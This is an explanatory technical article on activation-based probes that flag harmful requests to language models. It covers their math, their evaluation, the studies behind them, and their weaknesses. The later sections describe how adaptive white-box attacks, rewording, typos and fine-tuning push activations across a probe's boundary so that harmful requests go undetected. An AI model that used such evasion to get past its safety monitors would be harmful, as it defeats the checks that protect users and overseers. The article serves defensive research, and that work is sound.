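# Adversarial robustness of activation-based harmful-content detectors for language models

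## How a detector reads a language model's activations

Companies that offer large language models to the public train them to refuse dangerous requests, such as requests for help building a biological weapon or breaking into a computer network. This training is imperfect, and some people write jailbreaks, which are inputs that make a model give harmful help it would normally refuse. Developers therefore add separate safeguards that check the model's inputs and outputs. Often the safeguard is a second language model that reads the text. An activation-based detector, also called a probe, is a much smaller classifier that reads the numbers the protected model computes while processing the text. Its adversarial robustness is how well it keeps working when somebody deliberately changes an input to get past it.

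### From tokens to a flag

When a user types a question to a chatbot, the software splits the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and looks up a starting vector (a list of numbers) for each token. In Llama-3.3-70B, an open-weight model from Meta, each vector holds 8,192 numbers and passes through 80 layers. Each layer computes an update from a token's current vector and information from earlier tokens, then adds the update to the vector. This running vector is called the residual stream. After the last layer, the model uses the residual stream to predict the next token, appends that token to the text and repeats the process until the answer is complete.

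An activation is the vector for one token at one layer. Because each layer mixes in context, an activation from the middle of the model reflects much more than the identity of its token. The word "shot" has one activation in a sentence about vaccines and quite another in a sentence about cameras. In the same way, an activation can carry information about whether a request is dangerous, and for some concepts that information is simple enough for a weighted sum to pick out. That is what a linear probe computes:

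s = w·h + b

p = 1 / (1 + e^(−s))

Here h is the activation. The vector w holds one weight for each number in h, and w·h means multiplying each number by its weight and adding up the results. The bias b shifts every score up or down by the same amount. The second line is the sigmoid function, which converts s to a value between 0 and 1. For example, with three numbers instead of 8,192, if h = (2, −1, 0.5), w = (1.2, 0.4, −0.6) and b = −1, then s = 2.4 − 0.4 − 0.3 − 1 = 0.7, and p is about 0.67.

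The developer picks a threshold, and the system flags any input or answer whose score is above it. With a threshold of 0.9, the system does not flag the example above. Because the sigmoid preserves the order of scores, a threshold of 0.9 on p is equivalent to a threshold of about 2.2 on s, and either p or s can serve as the score. The decision boundary is the set of activations whose score exactly equals the threshold. For a linear probe, this is a flat surface perpendicular to w. The developer separately chooses what happens after a flag. The system might refuse the request, cut the answer off midway, or send the exchange to a check that uses more compute.

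The designer also has to choose which layer and which tokens the probe reads. The probe can score only the last token of a request, or it can score every token and combine the scores with a pooling rule such as the average or the maximum. A recent system from Reflection AI scores every token in both requests and answers. Alfano, Stein and colleagues (2026), in *Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse*, plot its output over 19 consecutive tokens of a harmful request. The score starts near zero and rises as the request continues, and the system flags the request at the first token that scores above the threshold. Their probe is more elaborate than a linear one because a small recurrent network first condenses the activations so far into a vector u, but the last step uses the linear probe's formula with u in place of h.

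### Learning the weights

The values of w and b come from labelled examples. Tillman and Mossing (2025), in *Investigating task-specific prompts and sparse autoencoders for activation monitoring*, describe the baseline method as logistic regression on one layer's activations. The developer runs the language model over each example, leaves the model itself unchanged, and stores the activation h with a label y, which is 1 for harmful and 0 for harmless. Training then looks for the w and b that make the following loss small on average:

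L = −[y log p + (1 − y) log(1 − p)]

The loss is close to zero when p is close to the label, and it grows without limit as the probe becomes confident of the wrong answer. Working out the slope of L gives a simple correction after each example, where η is a small step size:

w ← w − η(p − y)h

b ← b − η(p − y)

If a harmful example gets p = 0.2, then p − y is −0.8, and the correction adds a little of h to w, so similar activations will score higher. A harmless example that scores too high has the opposite effect. Developers usually also penalize large weights, because a probe with thousands of weights can otherwise fit chance patterns in its training set. For Llama-3.3-70B, training sets 8,193 numbers, compared with the 70 billion in the model. The procedure includes no definition of harm, so the weights come to reflect whatever differences separate the harmful training examples from the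 harmless ones.

### Recall, false-positive rate and AUROC

Imagine a test on 100 harmful and 1,000 harmless requests, with these invented results:

| Score | Harmful requests | Harmless requests |
|---|---|---|
| Above 0.9 | 60 | 10 |
| 0.5 to 0.9 | 30 | 90 |
| Below 0.5 | 10 | 900 |
| Total | 100 | 1,000 |

Recall is the share of harmful cases that the system flags. With the threshold at 0.9, the system flags 60 of 100 harmful cases, so recall is 60%, and the 40 cases it misses are false negatives. The false-positive rate is the share of harmless cases that the system flags by mistake, here 10 of 1,000, or 1%. Lowering the threshold to 0.5 raises recall to 90% but also raises the false-positive rate to 10%. Every probe has this tradeoff, so a recall figure means little without the false-positive rate.

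AUROC summarizes the trade-off in one number that does not depend on the threshold. It is the probability that a random harmful request scores above a random harmless one, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The requests in the table form 100,000 pairs of one harmful and one harmless request. The harmful request is in the higher band in 86,400 of these pairs, and the two share a band in 12,300. Counting each tie as half gives an AUROC of about 0.93.

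Despite its high AUROC, the same probe misses four in ten harmful requests at a 1% false-positive rate. Even that rate may be too high for a public service. If 100 out of a million requests are harmful, the probe catches 60 of them and also flags about 10,000 harmless requests. A detector that blocks users directly should therefore be judged by its recall at a very low false-positive rate, which can be poor even when AUROC is high.

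### Why developers want probes

A probe's main advantage is its low cost, because it reuses activations that the model already computes to answer. A safeguard that is itself a language model has to process all the text a second time. In the system that Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) describes, separate classifiers added 23.7% to the cost of running the model.

In *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes*, McKenzie, Pawar and colleagues (2025) compared the arithmetic operations needed by a probe and by a language model used as a monitor. A language model needs roughly two operations per parameter for each token, so a model with 8 billion parameters needs about 16 billion. Their probe on Llama-3.3-70B needs 2 × 8,192 = 16,384, about a million times fewer. A monitor with 70 billion parameters needs more than eight million times as many operations as the probe.

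These figures cover only the arithmetic. A working service must also move the activations to the probe and may have to hold back each token until its score arrives. Alfano and colleagues measured these effects on a model running on four graphics processors with 64 simultaneous users. When the probe shared one of those processors, output fell by 4.8% and the median wait for the first token rose from 288 to 385 milliseconds. Running the probe on a fifth processor cut the loss of output to 0.6%. A probe also works with only one model, so a developer who replaces the model must collect new activations and train the probe again. An outside firm without access to the activations can't use the method.

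There is less evidence for a second possible advantage, that activations reveal things the text does not. Oldfield, Im and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Do Activation Monitors Benefit from Original Model Computations?*, trained some monitors on the model's internal computations from the original conversation and others on the same model's computations from an altered copy, such as a paraphrase or the same text in another format. Every monitor had to predict whether a user's hint, or an instruction planted in retrieved data, had changed the model's answer. The monitors with the original computations always did better, but they beat the strongest alternative by at most 0.014 AUROC. These monitors were more complex than linear probes and the task was not harmful-content detection, so the result may not carry over exactly. If it does, a developer could process the text again and lose very little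 accuracy, and the advantage of probes would mostly be avoiding the computation of a second pass.

### Two studies that made the case

*Cost-Effective Constitutional Classifiers via Representation Re-use* (Cunningham, Peng and colleagues at Anthropic, 2025) compares several methods that use little computation to detect prompts seeking help with biological weapons. The team trained the detectors on about 70,000 synthetic prompts, half of them harmful. The harmful test prompts included about 4,000 dangerous questions, reworded or disguised in ways that the training data only partly covered. The other 2,500 came from an earlier exercise in which people had got harmful answers from a model. Many of the harmless test prompts were borderline, which makes false positives more likely than in ordinary traffic.

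The team compared linear probes on the largest Claude 3 Sonnet model, a version of that model with only its last layer retrained as a classifier, and separate smaller models that need 0.6% to 25% as much compute to run as the large one. They estimated that a simple probe needs about 0.1% as much, a figure they call illustrative because the model's design is confidential. They scored each method with a variant of AUROC that covers only false-positive rates between 0.1% and 10% and gives extra weight to the lower rates.

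The best probes performed better than the separate model with 2% compute overhead but worse than the one with 9%. One of these probes used the highest value of a running average of token scores. A probe that averaged over the whole prompt did worse than even the smallest separate model, because a few dangerous lines barely change the average of a long text. Retraining the last layer worked better than any probe and roughly matched the separate model with 25% overhead, at an estimated overhead of 4.25%. In a cascade, a first classifier that uses little compute passes suspicious cases to a second one that uses more. Putting the running-average probe or the retrained layer first reduced compute overhead more than tenfold with no significant loss of performance.

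Cunningham and colleagues state prominently that they had not tested adaptive attacks, meaning attacks developed against the particular defence under test. Their test was a static replay, which uses recorded attacks made without feedback from the defence. The people who wrote the 2,500 successful prompts had been attacking other models and knew nothing of these detectors. Cunningham and colleagues add that the performance of probes might drop more than that of separate classifiers under direct attack, partly because a probe sits inside the model the attacker is trying to manipulate. A developer can use their ranking to choose a method that recognises old attacks with little computation, but not to determine which method would hold up best against new ones.

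McKenzie and colleagues trained probes to detect "high-stakes" interactions, in which a model's output could have serious real-world consequences. This category is broader than harmful requests and includes a worried patient's question about medication as well as a request for help with a crime. OpenAI's GPT-4o generated about 8,000 training examples. The team read the residual stream of Llama-3.3-70B at layer 31 of 80, after comparing layers by cross-validation (repeatedly training on one part of the data and checking on the rest). They tested the probes on six outside datasets, including medical notes, mental-health discussions and conversations in which people had tried to provoke harmful answers. GPT-4o also supplied the labels for these datasets. McKenzie and colleagues report that human checkers agreed with its labels 86.7% of the time and with one another 77.6% of the time.

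The best probes reached a mean AUROC above 0.91, about the same as language-model monitors with 8 to 12 billion parameters. At a false-positive rate of 1%, they caught only 43% of the high-stakes cases, while the best language-model monitor caught 55%. The paper concludes that neither could be used alone where a false alarm directly affects a user, and it recommends probes as a first filter. Adding 32 labelled examples from the kind of traffic being tested raised the probes' mean AUROC from 0.91 to 0.94, and 256 examples raised it above 0.97, higher than any monitor in the comparison.

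The team then wrote around 100 difficult prompts by hand to find the probe's weaknesses. The probe classified a harmless remark about leaving through an emergency exit as high-stakes, but not after the word "emergency" was deleted. Jokes could lower the score of serious content, as could placing a dangerous request inside an ordinary one, and the vocabulary of ethics could mislead the probe about plainly unethical plans. The scores were also generally too low compared with GPT-4o's labels. These individual cases don't establish a failure rate, but they fit what one would expect from a weighted sum that has learned whatever separated its training examples. The team had anticipated this problem and removed training examples that a simple word-count classifier could sort with confidence. The probe clearly beat a classifier built on word statistics, so it did learn more than vocabulary, but it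 still depended partly on signal words.

Google and Anthropic have since put probes into production. Kramár, Engels and colleagues describe Google's use of them for its Gemini models in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026), and *AI Safety at the Frontier Paper Highlights of January 2026* (2026) reports Anthropic's use. In *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026), Anthropic researchers pair a linear probe with a separate classifier.

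## Deciding what to detect and which attacker to withstand

Before training a probe, a developer has to choose what it should flag, which attackers it must withstand and how many false alarms are acceptable. A probe that does well under one set of choices can be useless under another.

### Topic, request or answer

Suppose a user asks a chatbot how to secretly read a partner's private messages, and the chatbot declines and suggests talking to the partner. The request is mildly harmful but the answer is harmless, so a probe for harmful requests should flag this exchange and a probe for harmful answers should not. A probe for the topic of phone surveillance would flag it too, along with a question from someone who fears that a partner is reading their messages.

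A request probe can act before the model writes anything, but it also flags some requests that the model would have refused anyway. An answer probe reacts only when the model produces something harmful, but it has to keep running while the model writes. For Gemini, Kramár and colleagues built a probe for harmful cybersecurity requests, which are hard to detect because they closely resemble common defensive ones. *Constitutional Classifiers++* describes a classifier that judges the answer together with the request, because some answers look harmless on their own. People paid to break this classifier found 2 serious weaknesses in 226,000 queries, compared with 13 in 695,000 for an older system that judged requests and answers separately. That is about half the rate, although two cases are too few for a precise comparison. Both systems used language models as classifiers, but a probe's designer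 must also choose whether to judge requests and answers together or separately.

The training labels define what a detector is trained to detect. *Deep Research Agents Brings Deeper Harm* (2025) labels a harmful question as harmful when it appears alone or with a helpful answer, and as harmless when a refusal follows it. It reports 91% test accuracy for a probe trained on these labels. If every exchange containing a harmful question were labeled harmful, the same procedure would produce a detector of harmful requests instead.

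A test set must include refusals to show whether a detector responds to harmful content in the input or to harmful behavior by the model. In *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark*, Pramod, Oldfield and Bibi (2026) tested monitors that read the text of an AI agent's work. In one part of the benchmark, the agent finds a malicious instruction in a tool's output, such as an email, and either follows or refuses it. Monitors that judged the incoming content had an AUROC of 0.52, close to chance, because the same kind of instruction appears in both cases. Monitors that judged the agent's own actions reached 0.99.

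A probe can also pick up whether the model is about to refuse, even though the developer never chose that as a target. Mishra, Chatterjee and Maniyar (2026), in *Faithful Latent Harm Monitors Work No Better Than the Model's Own Behaviour*, compared 38 activation-based detectors across 15 models. At the last token of the user's request, the detectors' scores were largely independent of whether the model went on to refuse. At the last token before the answer, they tracked whether that model refused. The later position gave a recall of 44%, compared with 32% for treating the model's refusals as flags at the same false-positive rate. Part of that gain came from refusals that the study's phrase matching had missed. A probe that tracks refusal can look accurate but add little protection when the model is fully willing to help.

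### What the attacker can see and change

The four levels of access in the table are not strictly ordered, because a customer may be able to fine-tune a model (train it further on new examples) without seeing its weights.

| Access | What the attacker can observe or change | Who realistically has it |
|---|---|---|
| Text only | Sees the answers, with no direct sign of a flag | Users of a service that handles flags silently |
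| Text and flags | Also sees which attempts triggered a flag | Users of a service that visibly blocks flagged exchanges |
| White-box | Knows all weights and can compute every activation and score | Anyone if the developer publishes the model and detector; otherwise insiders or thieves |
| Fine-tuning | Can change the model, and with it the activations that the probe reads | Customers of a fine-tuning service; anyone with an open-weight model |

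Many users of commercial services learn when a detector flags an exchange. Anthropic's *Handle streaming refusals* explains that when a classifier stops an answer, the API returns the stop reason "refusal", with a category and an explanation. This helps honest customers fix their software, but it also lets an attacker see which attempts failed.

In June 2026 Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 with invisible safeguards on certain requests about developing frontier language models, then made them visible after complaints. "We made the wrong tradeoff," a spokesperson told Fortune (2026). In a statement quoted on the programmer Simon Willison's blog, the company said visible safeguards take time to make robust because people can test them for weaknesses. It said it had been able to target the invisible ones more narrowly and release them quickly with very few false positives. Hiding flags deprives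 attackers of feedback, but it also keeps legitimate users from learning why they got a worse answer.

Attackers can do far more once a detector is published. Aremu, Ognev and colleagues (2026) point out in *Adaptively Robust LLM Monitoring via Activation Watermarking* that an attacker with a local copy can search for a working input offline. The provider never sees the failed attempts, so it can't respond to them. This matters most when a hosted service relies on a published model and detector, because someone who runs both privately can simply switch the detector off.

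Fine-tuning can weaken a probe even when nobody intends it to. *Harmfulness Remains Linearly Decodable While Refusal Behavior Degrades under Benign Fine-Tuning* (2026) applies an unchanged probe to models fine-tuned on harmless examples. Just before the answer, the harmful requests that the fine-tuned models complied with had a median position of 0.39 on the probe's scale, compared with 0.62 for those they still refused and 0 for harmless requests. At the end of the request, the complied-with requests stayed at 0.95, close to the refused ones. These results give developers who offer fine-tuning a reason to read activations at the end of the request and to retest the probe on fine-tuned versions. They provide little evidence about how the probe would perform against a customer who fine-tunes a model specifically to defeat it.

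### When an attack counts as successful

An attack succeeds only if the detector misses it and the model still gives an answer the attacker can use to cause harm. If the model refuses or produces nonsense, the missed detection does no harm. Overall recall doesn't reflect this difference because it counts every harmful request equally.

Karne (2026), in *Safety Monitors Mostly Catch What the Model Already Refuses*, compared how often monitors catch harmful requests that a model refuses and harmful requests that it answers. Karne wrote 647 requests in three wordings each, from indirect to blunt, and sampled eight answers per request from Gemma-4-31B-IT. Every monitor's threshold was set to give a 1% false-positive rate on ordinary conversations. On the indirect wordings, a linear probe had an AUROC of 0.91 and flagged 43% of the requests. It caught 67% of the requests the model refused but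 only 21% of those it answered at least once, which is the relevant recall for a developer who wants to prevent harmful answers.

A developer also has to define "usefully harmful". *Constitutional Classifiers++* counts an answer if it satisfies at least half as many grading criteria as an answer from a model without safeguards. The test has eight target questions, and an attack is a high-risk vulnerability if it gets such answers to more than five. These thresholds are somewhat arbitrary, but a developer has to set them because getting past a classifier often makes the model's answers worse. One attack reduced Claude Opus 4's accuracy on a set of difficult science questions from 74.2% to 32.3%, and another reduced it to 49%. The difference suggests that an attacker might find a method that reduces accuracy less.

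### How many false alarms are affordable

For a service with 10 million exchanges a day, nearly all of them harmless, a false-positive rate of 0.1% produces about 10,000 false alarms daily, and a rate of 1% produces about 100,000. The table adds the invented assumptions that 1,000 of the exchanges are harmful, recall is 50% at the stricter threshold and 80% at the looser one, and a human reviewer spends five minutes on each flag.

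| | 0.1% false-positive rate | 1% false-positive rate |
|---|---|---|
| False alarms per day | about 10,000 | about 100,000 |
| Harmful exchanges flagged | 500 | 800 |
| Share of flags that are correct | 4.8% | 0.8% |
| Reviewers needed, at eight hours a day | about 110 | about 1,050 |

Catching 300 more harmful exchanges also produces 90,000 more false alarms. Whether that is acceptable depends on how bad the harm is and on what follows a flag. If a flag only sends the exchange to a second classifier, a false-positive rate of 1% may be reasonable. If it blocks the user, even 0.1% is a lot. Anthropic's newer system, described in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, flagged 0.05% of real traffic, compared with 0.38% for its predecessor. On 10 million exchanges a day, that would mean 5,000 flags instead of 38,000, counting both correct flags and false alarms.

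False alarms also affect some users more than others. The original *Constitutional Classifiers* had a false-positive rate of 1.50% on a set of easier chemistry questions and 26.05% on expert-level ones. A service could therefore stay within its overall limit on false positives while blocking about a quarter of a working chemist's questions. Larger classifiers generally had lower rates on these questions, which suggests that limited understanding of chemistry was part of the problem.

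The budget can change with the model and with what happens after a request is flagged. Anthropic chose a wider safety margin for Fable 5.1 because of the model's stronger cyber abilities, and accepted that its classifiers would block some harmless or borderline requests. The company also made false alarms less disruptive. According to its support pages, most users whose requests the Fable safeguards block can still get an answer from a less capable model.

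### Harmful requests and their harmless twins

A low false-positive rate on everyday traffic doesn't show that a probe can separate harmful requests from legitimate ones on the same subject. In *The Entanglement Wall*, Schwarz (2026) tested this separation with 450 pairs of requests. Each pair shares a topic and similar framing, but one request asks for harmful help and the other for help with legitimate work. For example, one might ask for help adapting a malicious program for an attack, and the other for help analyzing the same program during an authorized investigation. Language models drafted the pairs, and Schwarz reviewed and labelled them by hand.

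Schwarz trained one probe for each of five open-weight models with 7 to 32 billion parameters, using 100 harmful requests and 100 ordinary instructions. For each request, Schwarz took the largest value of every activation component across the tokens, which gives a single vector z. The weights come from the difference between the average z of the harmful examples and that of the harmless ones:

v = (μ_harmful − μ_harmless) / ‖μ_harmful − μ_harmless‖

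s = v·z

Schwarz used a separate set of 200 requests to choose the layer and the threshold, setting the threshold so that about 95% of the harmful requests in this set scored above it. Schwarz then applied the probes to the pairs without further changes.

On a broad test set, the five probes had AUROCs of 0.996 to 0.999, but these fell to 0.701 to 0.860 on the main cohort of 70 pairs, each made up of a harmful request and a harmless twin. At the transferred thresholds, the probes still caught 94.3% to 100% of the harmful requests, but they also blocked 68.6% to 98.6% of the harmless twins (the highest rate, 69 of 70, was with Llama 3.1 8B). At the same thresholds, they blocked at most 1.2% of the prompts in XSTest, a set of harmless requests with alarming words such as "kill", so checking false positives only on XSTest would have missed the problem.

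The probes scored the harmful request higher than its harmless twin in 82.9% to 92.9% of the pairs, but one threshold has to serve every topic. Suppose a harmful request about explosives scores 8 and its twin 7, while a harmful request about locks scores 5 and its twin 4. Each pair is in the right order, but any threshold low enough to catch both harmful requests also flags the harmless question about explosives.

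Moving the threshold helped only partly. When Schwarz chose new thresholds on some pairs and tested them on others, the average of the miss rate and the false-positive rate was still 22.9% to 32.9%, where guessing would give 50%. Three other types of classifier trained on the same data blocked far fewer twins, between 0% and 21.4%, but caught only 20.0% to 67.1% of the harmful requests. AUROC also fell for every model in the three secondary cohorts, which had 43, 120 and 217 pairs. Three of the five probes met all the criteria Schwarz had set in advance for calling the failure an "entanglement wall", and the other two gave mixed results.

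Still, the activations contained information that could separate the twins. Schwarz trained new classifiers directly on matched pairs from three of the models, and these reached AUROCs of 0.980 to 0.995 on held-out pairs and 0.930 to 0.982 on two other cohorts. Probes based on about 3,000 more varied requests, with a correction for how activations normally vary, also did better. They caught 87.1% to 97.1% of the harmful requests in the main cohort and blocked 12.9% to 25.7% of the twins, but recall fell as low as 56.2% on other cohorts.

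Two text classifiers that used only word or character patterns had the same weakness. Their AUROCs fell from 0.976 and 0.987 to 0.535 and 0.567, lower than those of the probes. After training on the pairs, they reached about 0.95, so the wording of the twins also contains clues to the label. The activations added no measurable advantage over these clues.

The study's training sets were tiny, and the contrast between crimes and everyday instructions was so obvious that a probe needed to learn little beyond the subject. The pairs are synthetic, and no second person labelled them. An automated judge agreed with 94.2% of the individual labels but rated only 72.1% of the pairs as having the same framing. The study didn't test adaptive attackers. Its results show how badly a broadly trained probe can fail on legitimate work, but not how often such requests occur in real traffic.

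*Prompt-Injection Probes Learn the Conversation, Not Just the Injection* (2026) reports a similar result for a related task, detecting malicious instructions in the data an agent reads. The standard probe separated inputs with injections from matched clean inputs with an AUROC of 0.87 to 0.90, but at its default threshold it flagged 70% to 80% of the clean inputs.

A topic detector annoys legitimate users because the people who most often discuss a dangerous subject are frequently those who study it or defend against it. It is also easier to evade. If its score depends on features that were typical of harmful training examples, an attacker can lower the score by removing some of those features from the request, while still seeking the same harmful answer. Developers who raise the threshold to spare legitimate users make evasion easier still, because the attacker then doesn't have to lower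 the score as much.

Karne's results show this for directness of wording, which is another imperfect stand-in for harm. The linear probe flagged 94% of the blunt requests, 79% of the direct ones and 43% of the indirect ones, although their aim was the same. The model answered 12, 71 and 340 of the 647, respectively. Wording that lowered the probe's score also made the model more likely to comply, so the probe and the model's refusals tended to fail together.

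### Do activation monitors resist attacks better?

*Activation Monitoring*, a 2024 workshop paper, reports that probes are competitive with strong text classifiers in accuracy and more robust to adversarial pressure "across all levels of access". It also reports that the two kinds of monitor make uncorrelated errors, which would make them useful to combine.

Later work is much less encouraging. With white-box access, the attacks in *Obfuscated Activations Bypass LLM Latent-Space Defenses* cut a probe's recall from 100% to 0% while 90% of the jailbreaks still worked. Kramár and colleagues state that their improved probes do not significantly reduce the success rate of adaptive attacks. Anthropic's favourable 2025 results for probes came only from a static replay.

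Differences in attackers and tests can explain much of this disagreement. Greater robustness is relative, so a probe could withstand an attack that defeats a text classifier and still fall to zero recall under a stronger one. "White-box" describes only what the attacker knows, so a better white-box attack may succeed where a weak one failed with the same access. To rank the two kinds of monitor, researchers would have to attack both with equal effort and count only attacks that produce usefully harmful answers.

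Even without an adaptive attacker, the general ranking looks doubtful. In *When Do Model Internals Help?* (2026), which compares monitors on complete answers, probes have AUROCs of 0.965 to 0.982 and text monitors 0.995 to 0.996. Karne tested both kinds on 344 requests that the model refused in their bluntest wording but answered in a softer one. The three activation monitors missed 259 to 270 of these and the four text classifiers missed 153 to 321, so which kind did better depended on the text classifier. Karne also found that 15 of 21 pairs of monitors missed the same requests more often than they would if their errors were independent, which weakens the 2024 claim about uncorrelated errors. A developer therefore can't assume that reading activations makes a detector harder to attack, and should expect an ordinary probe to fail against a capable attacker with white-box access.

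## How a changed input moves the score across the boundary

To avoid being flagged, an attacker has to change the input until its activation falls on the harmless side of the decision boundary. The difficulty depends partly on the activation's distance from the boundary, which has a simple formula for a linear probe.

### The distance to a flat boundary

Suppose a changed input turns the activation h into h + δ. The bias stays the same, so the score changes by

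w·δ = ‖w‖ ‖δ‖ cos θ

Here ‖w‖ and ‖δ‖ are the lengths of the two vectors, and θ is the angle between them. For a δ of a given length, the score falls most when δ points in exactly the opposite direction to w. The shortest δ that brings a score s down to the threshold t therefore has this length:

distance = |s − t| / ‖w‖

*DeepFool* (2015), which studies how small a change can fool an image classifier, includes the threshold in the bias, so the boundary is at s = 0 and the distance to it is |s| / ‖w‖.

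For example, if a request scores 3 above the threshold and w has length 2, its activation is 1.5 from the boundary. If the activation has length 50, that distance is 3% of its length. A change that points 60 degrees away from the best direction has to be twice as long to reach the boundary, and a change at right angles to w doesn't affect the score.

A high score doesn't by itself mean that an activation is far from the boundary. If a developer multiplies w, the bias and the threshold by ten, the same request scores 30 above the threshold instead of 3, and the sigmoid turns that into a probability close to 1. The length of w also grows from 2 to 20, so the distance is still 1.5. To compare the margins of two probes, a developer has to divide each margin by the length of that probe's w, then compare the result with the typical length of activations at that layer.

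A random change moves the score far less than a chosen change of the same length, because nearly all of a random change is at right angles to w when the activations hold 8,192 numbers. A random change of length 1.5 would typically move the score in the example by about 0.03. Moving it by 3 would typically take a random change of length 136, almost three times as long as the activation itself. Fawzi, Fawzi and Frossard (2015), in *Analysis of classifiers' robustness to adversarial perturbations*, proved that for linear classifiers in general, robustness to random noise exceeds robustness to the worst change by a factor proportional to √d, where d is the number of dimensions. A probe that performs well when a developer adds random noise to its inputs may therefore still be easy to defeat with a chosen change.

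Changes in text fall between random and perfectly aimed. *Latent Undertow* (David, Fomin and LeVi, 2026) measured how ordinary typing errors change activations in three open-weight models with up to about 8 billion parameters. At the mistyped token, the activation kept roughly the same length but turned by 43 to 56 degrees on average. Turning an activation of length 50 by 43 degrees moves it by about 37, which is 24 times the distance to the boundary in the example. However, most of this movement is not along w, and the movement shrinks to less than 15% of its original size within about ten tokens, so a typo usually doesn't change the classification.

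Adding a few typing errors to each message lowered the recall of a linear probe on the last token of the user's message from 97.4% to 85.4% at a 1% false-positive rate. AUROC stayed above 0.99, so most harmful messages still scored above most harmless ones, but many had been close enough to the threshold to fall below it. David and colleagues designed the errors as a stress test, so the 12-point loss isn't an estimate of what happens with real users. It does show that a score can cross the boundary without anyone searching for a way to move it.

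### Why an accurate probe can have a nearby boundary

Accuracy depends only on which side of the boundary each example falls, and AUROC depends only on the order of the scores, so neither measures how far examples are from the boundary. A probe can classify every test example correctly even when all of them lie very close to the boundary.

Fawzi and colleagues consider small square images that contain either a vertical or a horizontal line. They add a small number a to every pixel of the images with vertical lines and subtract it from every pixel of the others. A linear classifier can then label every image correctly by adding up the brightness, without using the direction of the line. Each image lies a√d from this classifier's boundary, where d is the number of pixels. With 25 pixels and a = 0.01, the distance is 0.05, about 2% of the length of the image vector, and no other linear classifier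 that labels every image correctly has a larger average distance. A quadratic classifier can recognise the direction of the line, and changing its output takes a much larger, plainly visible change to the image.

The same paper proves that a linear classifier with few errors can't be robust if the average examples of the two classes lie close together. This probably matters for the hardest part of harmful-content detection, separating dangerous requests from legitimate ones on the same subject. A probe may separate them with high accuracy by relying on a small but consistent difference, as the brightness classifier does, but a small change to the input can then cancel that difference.

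Fitting the boundary closely to the training data can make it less reliable on new examples. In *Geometry-Lite*, Sim and Park (2026) compared ways of drawing the boundary on nine models and seven safety benchmarks. Linear boundaries optimised on the training data separated that data sharply, but a simpler rule based on the average activation of each class separated the classes more reliably on a set of hard examples held out in advance. These examples were not attacks, but an attacker can exploit the same weakness by writing inputs unlike the training data.

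A nonlinear probe has a curved boundary, and there is no exact formula for the shortest way to it. Close to a single activation, however, a smooth curve looks almost flat, so the earlier formula still gives an estimate:

distance ≈ |s − t| / ‖∇s‖

For a nonlinear probe, the vector ∇s takes the place of w. It lists how fast the score changes with each number in the activation. Ordinary training optimizes the probe, like a linear one, to put examples on the correct side of the boundary, but not to keep them far from it. The line-direction example shows that a more flexible classifier can be more robust if it learns a better concept, but flexibility alone doesn't ensure that it will. When David and colleagues replaced their linear probe with a small neural network reading the same token, the typing errors lowered recall by 12.5 points, compared with 12.0 for the linear probe.

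### A lower score does not mean that the information is gone

When a probe misses an attack, we know only that the score fell below the threshold. The model may still have recognized the harm, and its activations may still represent it.

Suppose that harmful requests score 6, harmless ones score 2 and the threshold is 4. An attacker changes the harmful requests so that they score 1. The probe now misses all of them, and because every harmful request scores below every harmless one, AUROC is 0. Yet a probe with the sign of w reversed would still separate the two groups perfectly. An AUROC near 0 therefore means that the ranking is reversed. If the scores held no information about harm, AUROC would be near 0.5.

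The defender can't just reverse the score's sign, because unchanged requests would then get the wrong label, and the defender doesn't know which requests an attacker has changed. But another classifier can still use the information, so retraining a probe on attacked inputs can recover the signal.

Erasing the information is a much stronger condition. *LEACE* (2023), which presents a method for removing a concept from a model's activations, defines a concept as linearly erased when no linear classifier can predict the label better than one that ignores the activation and always gives the same output. The paper proves that this happens exactly when both classes have the same average activation. Equal averages are enough because, with a convex loss such as the logistic loss used to train probes, a linear classifier's average loss on a class is at least as large as its loss on that class's average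 activation. If the averages are identical, the classifier can do no better than if every example had that same activation.

Equal averages are a property of groups of examples, so one evasive input can't show erasure. Even after linear erasure, a nonlinear probe might still find a difference, for example if harmful activations were more spread out than harmless ones. To support a claim that an attack erased the information, a researcher would have to train new classifiers on attacked examples and show that they fail on other attacked examples.

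In their comparison of 38 detectors, Mishra, Chatterjee and Maniyar cite a 2026 finding by Ball and colleagues that effective jailbreaks suppress the model's representation of harmfulness. This suppression could lower the scores of more than one probe, which would explain why different probes sometimes miss the same attack. The suppressed signal is weaker but not necessarily absent.

### The model may not use what the probe reads

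Training a probe finds a direction in the model's activations that correlates with the harmful label, without testing whether the model uses that direction to produce its answer. If the model doesn't use it, an attacker can change the input to lower the score while the model still gives the same harmful answer.

Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026), in *Decodability is Not Causality*, tested this dependence for a probe that detects truth rather than harm. They gave Gemma-2-9B-Instruct factual statements, told it to answer deceptively, and recorded whether it said "True" or "False". They then used a sparse autoencoder, a tool that approximates each activation as a sum of learned directions called features:

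h ≈ f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + …

w·h ≈ f₁(w·d₁) + f₂(w·d₂) + …

Each d is a direction, and each f measures how active that direction is. A feature with a large w·d strongly affects the probe's score. The team ranked the features by this effect and, separately, by how sensitive the model's preference for "True" over "False" was to each one. The top 200 features on each list had only 22 in common, about nine times the overlap expected by chance.

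Next, the team removed features from the activations and let the model continue. Removing features that were on both lists changed 13% to 27% of the answers, depending on the number removed. Removing an equal number that ranked high only for the probe changed 6%, and removing random ones changed 1%. Removing the probe-only features moved the probe's score by 24%, compared with 5% for the shared features. So the score can change a lot when behavior changes little, and vice versa.

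The contrast was weaker when the team chose the features on half of the statements and tested them on the other half. In that test, 12.2% of answers changed for shared features and 8.5% for probe-only ones. The study also covers only one model and one-word answers about facts. Its results make it plausible that a harm probe reads features the model hardly uses, but don't establish how often this happens.

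There is evidence that recognising a harmful request and refusing it are separate inside the model. *The Geometry of Harmfulness in Multi-Turn Attacks* (2026) summarises a 2025 study by Zhao and colleagues, who measured activations and also changed them directly to test this. They found that a model can represent a request as harmful and still comply, or refuse a request that it represents as harmless.

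Karne measured how far rewording alone can move a refusal reading, in standard deviations of the reading across 10,000 harmless prompts. The threshold for a 1% false-positive rate was 3.44. Requests that Gemma-4-31B-IT refused averaged between 6.3 and 8.3, and requests that it answered averaged between 2.5 and 3.1. For 284 requests, the model refused the direct wording but answered a more indirect one, and the average reading fell by 5.0 from the first to the second. As with the linear probe in the same study, the reading and the model's behavior changed together. By contrast, the typing errors in *Latent Undertow* usually left the model's answer much the same, and only the probe failed.

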